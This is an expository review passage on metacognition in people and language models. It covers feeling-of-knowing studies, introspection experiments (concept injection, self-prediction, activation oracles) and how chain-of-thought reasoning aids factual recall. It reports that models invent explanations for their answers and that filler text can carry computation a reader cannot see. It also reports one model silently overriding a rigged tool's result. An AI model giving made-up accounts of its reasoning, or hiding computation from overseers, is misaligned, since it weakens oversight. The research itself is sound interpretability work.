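### Whatever comes to mind

Koriat thought that people also judge whether they know an answer by what they find when they search for it. Someone trying to remember a name may recover a first letter, a rhythm or a related name. On Koriat's account, people can't tell directly whether these fragments are correct, so they feel more strongly that they know the answer when more fragments come to mind and when they come more easily.

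Most earlier studies could not test this, because their designs assumed that people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a participant has to name the principality between France and Spain. The experimenter moves on if they say "Andorra", but treats "Liechtenstein" as a failure to recall and asks whether they feel that they know the answer. The participant may have felt equally sure of either answer, and can tell from the follow-up question that "Liechtenstein" was wrong.

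Koriat avoided this by asking for the judgment every time. Thirty students saw a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second, and then spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words. They then reported as many letters as they could remember and rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight options. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, to discourage guessing. Because the strings were random, the students had little reason to find one more familiar than another.

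| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings later recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters people reported, and it predicted recognition well. But among strings for which people reported the same number of correct letters, each additional wrong letter tended to raise the feeling of knowing and lower the chance of recognising the string. In two cases, people reported the previous string instead, so all four letters they gave were wrong, yet their feeling-of-knowing ratings averaged 90.

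People's judgments were accurate overall because 89% of the letters they reported were correct. When nearly everything that comes to mind is right, the amount that comes to mind is a good sign of knowledge. Koriat concludes that the accuracy of the feeling of knowing reflects people's memory more than their ability to monitor it. Deceptive questions reverse the relationship. People who wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia can be very sure of it because the name comes to mind easily.

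Koriat (1995) extended the account to general-knowledge questions, where the feeling of knowing again rose with the accessibility of answers, regardless of what people later recognised. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) reported a different pattern in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*. They asked 26 people for their feeling of knowing before asking what they could recall about the answer. The feeling was related to correct partial knowledge but not to incorrect partial knowledge, so people may have some sense of whether a fragment is right. Koriat's account is compatible with this, because correct information tends to come to mind more easily than incorrect information, and ease is one of the cues people use.

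The experiments with altered arithmetic problems and wrong letters both count against the idea of a monitor that detects the correct answer. They also show that familiarity and accessibility matter separately. Schunn and colleagues made problems more familiar without giving people answers to retrieve, and Koriat found differences between strings that were all about equally unfamiliar. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) combines the two accounts. It proposes that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early on, and that what comes to mind matters later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough for the person to keep searching.

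### On the tip of the tongue

In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) found that people in the tip-of-the-tongue state can often recall fragments of information about a word, such as its first letter or number of syllables, when they can't recall the word itself. Brown and McNeill describe one search in which the wrong words kept coming to mind. Those words and the missing one all began with "Co", had two syllables and were stressed on the first.

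People can therefore report parts of a word before they recall all of it, which complicates the claim that familiar facts arrive with nothing before them. But they notice these parts when retrieval stalls. A person who says "Paris" at once doesn't first notice that the word has two syllables and begins with P. The parts also describe only the word's form and don't explain why it is the right answer.

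A tip-of-the-tongue state is informative about what people know. *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation* reports that when people had this state or a strong feeling of knowing while trying to name famous faces, their confidence ratings better separated right from wrong choices on a later recognition test. But the fragments of a word that come to mind can also mislead. Koriat notes that people sometimes eventually retrieve the word and find that the fragments were unrelated to it.

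### Cues that only the person has

If people infer what they know, an observer with the same cues should infer it equally well. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested this in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*. In their study, 106 people tried to answer general-knowledge questions and predicted which of the unanswered ones they would get right on a multiple-choice test. An observer who had watched each person's attempts made the same predictions, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person.

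The participants predicted best, followed by the observers and then the judges. Observers could use visible behaviour, and both their predictions and the participants' own were related to how quickly a participant gave up, whether they gave a wrong answer or none, and how plausible a wrong answer was. Since the participants predicted better than the observers, they must have had other information as well.

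This meets the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for awareness of a mental process, and it is evidence of privileged access. But it doesn't show that Hart's monitor exists, because a person who judges by a cue hidden from observers, such as a first letter that comes to mind, is still inferring. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) also point out that people's own predictions can reflect their particular background, whereas an average of other people's predictions can't. For example, someone who grew up in Andorra has good reason to expect to know its capital, even if most people don't.

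The cue-inference view has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people judge their memory using only cues that anyone could see, such as the topic and wording of the question. The experiment by Jameson and colleagues counts against this form for people. In the weak form, people also use private cues that their own attempt at retrieval produces. This form is consistent with the experiment, but it implies that reports can carry information about the retrieval attempt that an observer couldn't see.

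### What the view predicts for a language model

The strong form of this view predicts that a language model will report more confidence in its knowledge when a question mentions something famous. The model should be too confident that it knows Winston Churchill's shoe size, even if it never learned the number, and too doubtful that it knows the population of an obscure village, even if it learned the figure in training. Rephrasing a question in more familiar terms should also raise the model's confidence, even when this doesn't affect whether it can answer.

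Most questions can't test these predictions because a model that judged only by fame would often be right. Famous people and places appear in more of the training text, so a model usually does know more about them. Researchers need cases where fame doesn't match knowledge. They could follow Schunn and colleagues and train a model on many texts that mention an invented person without giving the person's birthplace. If the model became more confident that it knew the birthplace, it would be making the same mistake as people who saw arithmetic problems without learning the answers. Researchers could also teach the model the birthplace of someone it had rarely encountered and see whether its confidence rose.

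The experiment by Jameson and colleagues could also be adapted for language models. A second model, or a simple statistical predictor, would see only the questions and estimate which ones the first model would answer correctly. The strong form of the view implies that the first model would be no better at estimating this. If it were better, it would have to be using something the other predictor lacked, such as how strongly its own processing favoured one answer. The weaker form allows for that, so it comes close to the view that models can learn to read their internal states.

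People have evidence about where they learned a fact that a model lacks. Someone who heard yesterday that Bob Hope's father was a fireman may remember the speaker's voice or the room, and can infer the source from those details. A model has no autobiographical record of its training, so it has no memory of reading a page that it could examine for such details. Its claim that it learned a fact from an encyclopedia is normally, at best, an inference that encyclopedias contain such facts. A document in the current conversation is different, because the model's cache holds entries computed from it.

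The feeling of knowing a fact doesn't depend on remembering when one learned it. People can judge whether they know a country's capital from how familiar the question seems and what it brings to mind. A model could have counterparts to both cues when it processes a question, so its lack of autobiographical memory doesn't prevent it from judging what it knows.

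## The view that a model can learn to read its own internal states

When a user asks a transformer why it answered "Paris", the model can draw on keys and values that it computed while producing that answer. The states it describes could therefore cause its reply, which would make the reply a report rather than a guess. Proponents think that models already report their states this way occasionally, and that training can make them better at it.

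Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, sets three requirements for an introspective model. Its descriptions of itself must match its behaviour or internal workings. They must also change when those change. The third requirement, privileged access, is that the model must describe itself better than a different model could with the same resources and the same view of its inputs and outputs. This amounts to Nisbett and Wilson's test with a second model as the observer.

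Li expects models to pass because a model has direct access to its own computations, while an outside explainer has only what researchers give it. The explainer must also learn to interpret another model's internal representations, whereas a model describing itself can reuse the ones it already has. This argument shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model uses it.

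Lindsey adds two conditions to the requirement that a report depend on the state it describes. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must register the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because of the push, without having registered the state first. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets the second condition.

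### Predicting one's own answers

Much of the early evidence concerns how well models predict their own behaviour. According to Lindsey's review, Laine and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 could predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts fairly well without special training. But when two decision rules applied equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would follow.

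Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios. They also fine-tuned other models to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access.

Song and colleagues object that this may be ordinary prediction. They found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. After they controlled for similarity, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Identical twins might likewise predict each other's answers almost as well as their own without looking inward.

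*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how a model could predict its own behavior without inspecting its internal states. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions, teaching it to begin its replies with words chosen at random from a list of 50. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in training. General knowledge about chatbots could not explain the improvement, because the words were random. But the model had learned to link each question to a word, and it could have used the same link to predict its reply.

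A model that correctly predicts it would answer "Paris" may just be recalling "Paris" again. Its prediction would then be accurate without describing how the model retrieved the answer.

Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing reports about a process. Lindsey describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes, like the weights people give to a home's size or price. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. However, these weights had applied to many decisions during training, whereas a question about "Paris" concerns a single retrieval.

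### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested reports about internal states by creating the states. To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the result to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

*v* = *a*(bread) − *a*(average)

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *a* is the recorded activation, *h* is the residual stream, and *α* sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

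Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from having written the word. The publicly released versions of Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts also did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

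The ability is fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Models trained only to predict text reported injected patterns no more often when one was present than when there was none. Even successful replies may include invented details. After detecting an injected pattern for text in capital letters, the model called it "overly intense", and the experiment could not show whether that description was accurate.

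### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can say why it gave an answer. He showed a model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked what word came to mind. Before the model could reply, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

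He repeated the experiment but injected the concept of bread while the model processed the sentence, before "bread" appeared as its answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, the injection significantly reduced how often the model denied intending the answer, but only in a limited range of layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions. Injecting the concept during the later question about intent had no similar effect.

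The visible conversation was the same with and without the injection, so a judgment based on the text alone would not have changed. The model must have used something it had computed earlier. Lindsey suggests that attention compares the word in the text with the model's earlier prediction of what it would say. The evidence does not show which representations the model uses, and they could come from any stage between the raw input and the finished prediction.

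This shows that a model's account of its own answer can depend on a hidden state from before the answer, but also that such an account may reveal little about the reason for the answer. After accepting "bread" as intentional, the model invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind, without mentioning the injection that had actually caused it. A model might likewise detect that it had been about to say "Paris" and still make up an explanation of how it reached that answer.

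### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two open models much larger than Qwen3-8B. They separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept, which Lindsey had scored together. Mahowald had also worked with Song on the earlier objection.

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
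|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, lowest to highest layer average | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, lowest to highest layer average | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies. Both models detected injections far more often than they identified the injected concept. Their wrong guesses were unrelated to it and tended to be common, concrete words, most often "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what it is. When they name the right concept, it may be because the injection makes them more likely to say that word.

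Further experiments support this. When the researchers placed the concept word earlier in the conversation as the model's own reply, naming improved more than detection. At one layer of Qwen, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. When the injection stopped before the model began its reply, correct naming fell sharply.

The controls also showed a bias towards saying "yes". At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself. Even at one of the layers where the models did better, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands (29% of replies) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3%). It reported injections into itself more often than it made these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some real detection occurs.

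An ability to notice anomalies would do little to explain how a model recalled "Paris", because recalling a famous capital is routine for a model. Explaining the retrieval requires knowing what the model's internal states contained, and these models did worst at identifying that.

### Training a model to explain its own computations

Researchers can instead train a model on explanations checked by experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* for three kinds of question, one of them about factual recall. They wanted to know whether a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can learn to explain it.

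The recall task uses CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the explainer has to predict the result of activation patching.

1. Patch activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", at one word and averaged over a block of layers. Both prompts include the same short list of permitted answers. Record whether the answer changes from "France", and to what.
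2. Insert the copied values into the explainer's input as if they were a word. Tell it the text, layers and position, and ask how the output would change.
3. Train the explainer to give the result that step 1 produced, for example that the answer would change to "Italy".

In symbols, the training minimises

*L* = −𝔼[log *p*(*e* | *q*)]

where *q* is the question about a patch, *e* is the explanation that the patching experiment showed to be correct, and *p* is the probability that the explainer gives to it. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over questions. If the explainer gives the correct explanation a probability of 0.8, the loss for that question is about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.30. The explainer never has to perform the patching, but its training rewards it for knowing how the experiment would turn out.

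All the explainers in the next table had to explain Qwen3-8B. An exact match means that the explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be. The F1 score measures only how well it predicted whether the answer would change, giving equal weight to changed and unchanged answers.

| Explainer | Exact match | F1 for predicting a change | Correct answer named |
|---|---|---|---|
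| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without seeing the activation | 59.9% | 76.5 | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 18.8% |

Training greatly improved the models' explanations, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. The pattern was the same for Llama, which explained itself correctly in 48.6% of cases after training, compared with 41.7% for Qwen explaining Llama and 3.2% for Llama without training.

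But Qwen did better than Llama even without the activation. Supplying the activation added only about four percentage points, so most of Qwen's score did not depend on reading that internal state. A copy of Qwen can probably predict from the prompt what Qwen would normally answer, which helps whenever the patch leaves the answer unchanged. Song and colleagues described this kind of self-prediction. The extra four points are better evidence that the explainer reads an internal state.

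Li and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained models to describe features, which are patterns in a model's activations that respond to particular kinds of text. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. The closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, while the less similar Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In general, the trained models did better when their activations resembled those of the model they described. This fits Song and colleagues' objection, because a sufficiently similar model did just as well as the model itself. The method is still useful in practice, since a copy of any model is a near-perfect match for it.

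In the third task, the models predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer. Qwen scored 83.4% exact match on its own behaviour, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Untrained Qwen scored 8.9% and rarely reported that its answer depended on the hint, so training taught it to report this influence.

The recall result still falls short of explaining why the model recalled "Paris". The researchers selected the activation and gave it to the explainer, whereas in a conversation the model would have to find the relevant state among all those in its cache. The researchers also froze the model being explained and fine-tuned a copy as the explainer, so the explainer described what the original would do rather than what it would do itself after training.

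The question is also narrower, because an answer such as "Replacing these values would change the answer to Italy" covers only whether the values matter, not what they represent or how the model gets from them to a country. Li warns that even some correct explanations require no introspection. For example, anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

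### Keeping up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so explanations of its earlier behaviour may be out of date by the end of training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained this way describes its old or new behaviour.

They asked Qwen3-8B how its response would change if a particular cue were removed. The cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction telling it to treat a moral dilemma as the user's own or as someone else's, or a description of the person making a request. The researchers took the correct explanations from the original model and trained on

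*L* = 𝔼[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + *λ* 𝔼[KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*)]

The first part rewards correct explanations. The second discourages changes in behaviour. KL measures how far the model's current probabilities for its responses, *p*, have moved from the original ones, *p*₀, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty.

The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat during training. All the explanations it was trained on described its old behaviour, but when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty on behavioural change, explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

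Coupling seems to depend mainly on how closely the training explanations match the model's behaviour during training. In one experiment on hints, the researchers kept generating new explanations and deliberately made some wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right, but not at 60% or below. Explanations from a Llama model also produced coupling, even though they agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, but using them throughout reduced accuracy on Qwen's own behaviour from 88% to 69%. An experiment with learning rates gave some evidence against this account, so other factors may also matter.

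Guo and colleagues also patched activations to see whether behaviour and explanation shared a mechanism. Patches that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanation depends on some of the computation that produces the answer. But each question about an explanation included the original question, so the model could have worked out its answer again while explaining it, rather than reading a record of an earlier answer.

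These explanations concern cues in the prompt, and each model learned only one type of task. A model might learn to say correctly that removing "France" would change its answer from "Paris" without learning anything about how its weights connect "France" to "Paris".

### Putting activations into words

Other researchers train a separate model to describe the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build on earlier work by fine-tuning a language model, called an activation oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, a model played a game in which it had to hint at the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

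*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, without using anything the model worked out. If the oracle then correctly said "the model is thinking about France", someone who had read the question could have given the same answer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't require a question. It uses two models, both initially copied from the one under study. One turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

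*L* = 𝔼‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions must carry a good deal of information about them. Nothing in this loss requires each sentence to be true.

Some descriptions have held up under other tests. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict or where its answer came from. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later returned to that answer instead of the tool's. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this account.

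But the descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read, and further training did not make them less frequent. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and that statements were more reliable when they recurred at several positions in the text. They could check these statements against the text, but had no comparable way to check most claims about what the model was thinking. They also found that activation oracles made confident false claims, which were harder to interpret because the question could suggest a plausible answer.

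*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. An alternative training method kept this gain and added fewer of these details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) instead rewarded true statements about the text for a short period at the end of training. This made the descriptions much more accurate, but training this way for longer made them vague.

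Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether activations contain information that a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For nearly every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. The activations evidently held information that the model did not use when asked directly.

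The descriptions were less useful for identifying what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tried to use them to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but performance stopped improving early in training. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which methods of this kind were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case training a model to read them won't provide it.

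### What success would look like for "Paris"

A model that says "I recalled Paris because you asked about France" has not shown that it can read its internal states, since anyone who saw the conversation could say the same. A better test would use questions whose answer a model can reach by more than one route. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model might first identify France and then its capital, or go straight from the tower to the city. The answer is "Paris" either way, so a reader of the conversation could not tell which route the model took.

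Researchers could use activation patching to find which route the model took on many such questions, then ask the model which route it took. They would have to ask in an ordinary conversation, without giving it a selected activation. The model would need to identify the route more accurately than a closely related model that saw only the text. Its account should also change when researchers change the route without changing the text or the answer.

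A model may answer "What is the capital of France?" without any intermediate step. If so, a model that could read its own states would have to report that there was no such step, even though a user might find a story about French government more satisfying. Researchers would need to include such questions in the test, because a model trained to describe intermediate steps every time could learn to invent them.

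## The view that reasoning in words is part of recall

Many recent models write text called a chain of thought before their final answer. Developers train them to do this mainly because it helps with mathematics and programming. If it also helps a model find a fact, part of the retrieval happens in that text. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "Paris" could read the chain of thought instead of asking for an explanation afterwards.

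If reasoning in words is part of recall, that would weaken the argument that recall leaves nothing to report, because that argument assumed the model writes nothing between the question and the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance could report that he had thought of his uncle's surname before he recalled his mother's maiden name. A chain of thought might give a model similar intermediate steps, which anyone could read.

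It is less clear why a model would need intermediate steps to answer a single-hop question. Recalling the capital of Australia has no obvious equivalent to the partial products in long multiplication. Ma and Hewitt (2026) suggest in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that a model might still recall "Canberra" more easily after thinking about Australia's major cities and purpose-built capitals.

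### Reasoning switched on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how well the model uses what it has stored. Without documents or search tools, the models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asked for the maker of a product, a musician's label, the author of a work or a person's spouse.

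The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers drawn from the sample is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Suppose a model answers a question 10 times and is right twice. For *k* = 1, the result is simply 0.20. For *k* = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

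Large values of *k* help distinguish two ways reasoning could improve accuracy. Reasoning might make a model more reliable at giving answers it already produces occasionally, which would raise pass@1 but hardly change pass@100. Or it might lead to answers the model almost never produces otherwise, which would raise pass@100 too.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more as *k* grew. It nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA-Verified. However, luck can inflate results at large *k*. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a model scored a perfect 1 with 8,192 attempts. Luck is less of a concern for EntityQuestions, because Gekhman and colleagues chose question types with a great many possible answers.

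They also checked whether reasoning helped by breaking complicated questions into parts. They summarised its benefit as an average of the relative gains in pass@k, giving more weight to larger values of *k*:

Ω = Σ *k* · (on − off)/off ÷ Σ *k*

Here "on" and "off" are the values of pass@k with and without reasoning. For example, if reasoning raised pass@1 by 25% and pass@2 by 50%, the weighted average would be (1 × 25 + 2 × 50)/3, or about 42%.

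By this measure, reasoning helped simple questions about as much as those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. The comparison is imprecise, because about 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified are single-hop. But if reasoning helped mainly by breaking questions into steps, simple questions should have gained much less.

### Meaningless text also helps

The extra text might help because of what it contains or because writing it gives the model more computation. Each additional token adds another pass through all the layers, and later tokens can use the results through the KV cache. To separate these two explanations, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original.

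Compared with no reasoning, repeating a filler sentence raised accuracy on a single attempt by 5.6 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, to 26.2%, and by 9.7 points on EntityQuestions, to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain all of the gain.

In one case, the researchers asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but not with a single "Let me think."

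On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never fully matched ordinary reasoning. Results for longer reasoning are mixed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy on factual questions for most of 14 models. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), which tested newer models on the measured properties of molecules, found that they generally retrieved more stored values when they wrote more. But Claude Opus 5 retrieved over half of the values in two of the datasets with a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning as the other models.

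A model may do useful computation while processing filler that is meaningless to a reader. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models questions that combine recall with arithmetic, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Adding a row of dots or a counting sequence before the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. When a question required two recalled numbers, the researchers could read the first from the model's internal states at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer.

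To test whether the model used these states, the researchers copied the cache entries for the dots from one question into a second question, which added the same number to a different fact. This moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place on average in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The entries therefore carried information about the recalled fact.

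Filler is the clearest problem for the view that a chain of thought shows how a model recalled something. The model can retrieve a fact while it writes, and the retrieval can even depend on the writing, without the text describing any of it. But questions like the ones about Mozart have an intermediate result because the model must use the number it recalls, so they don't show that recalling a single fact has intermediate results of its own.

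### The tenth king of Nepal

When Gekhman and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found few step-by-step deductions. It mostly listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described plans to search. They suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. Use another model to extract the factual statements from the reasoning.
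2. Remove statements that only repeat the question.
3. Remove statements that link the correct answer, or the model's own answer, to the question.
4. Give the remaining facts to the model and ask the question again, either with reasoning switched off or with the facts in place of its reasoning.
5. Repeat step 4 with meaningless text of about the same length.

The facts helped much more than the meaningless text, even with reasoning switched off, and recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the facts worked as well as the full reasoning and used far less text.

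One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and supplied the other facts with reasoning switched off, and the model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

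After the third step, a list could still contain the answer, Birendra's name, in some other connection, and the model might have picked it out of the list instead of recalling it. The researchers therefore repeated the test after removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than the meaningless text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having the answer in the list, but not all of it.

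This is the best evidence that the content of a chain of thought contributes to recall. When a model lists nine kings and then names the tenth, the list helps produce the answer, and a reader can see that list.

### When the related facts are false

If a model retrieves an answer with the help of facts it has just recalled, mistakes in those facts should affect the answer. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in all 100 chains of thought for each question. They then compared the chains whose facts were all correct with the chains that contained at least one false fact.

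| | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| Correct answers, EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference probably comes from how difficult the questions are. A model that knows little about an obscure musician is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. To allow for this, the researchers compared different chains of thought for the same question. Across questions, they fitted a line relating accuracy when the chain of thought contained false facts to accuracy when it didn't. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. This means that a model that answered a question correctly 50% of the time when its facts were right would do so roughly 42% or 43% of the time when some were wrong.

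Even this smaller effect may not be entirely causal, because the researchers did not insert the false facts themselves. An attempt that starts badly could produce both a false fact and a wrong answer. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning would be a more direct test.

### Facts that only reasoning can reach

Priming can only work if the model has stored the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

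They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions correctly. Two questions asked about the fact in its original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two asked in reverse (which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

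By these measures, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning let models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. It helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions, where recall was weakest.

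Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations.

- **More varied answers.** Reasoning might lead a model to try more possibilities, so that it sometimes hits on the right one. But models trained to reason became more consistently correct, which extra variety can't explain.
- **Inference.** A model might work out the answer from other facts. It could recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that new bands often played at the Boardwalk there, and conclude that Oasis probably did too.
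- **Easier retrieval.** Recalling details about the band's early days might help the model retrieve the stored fact about its first gig.

They favour the last explanation because the questions are single-hop and reasoning mostly helped with stored facts. They accept that this doesn't rule out inference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Their test of storage is generous because a passage of about 100 words on the right subject is a strong cue, so "stored" here means that the model can produce the fact with enough help.

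The researchers compare these facts to words on the tip of a person's tongue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that giving the model just the first token of the answer also corrected many errors. Evidently, a hint can help a model even when it gives no reason to believe the answer.

### Searching memory in the open

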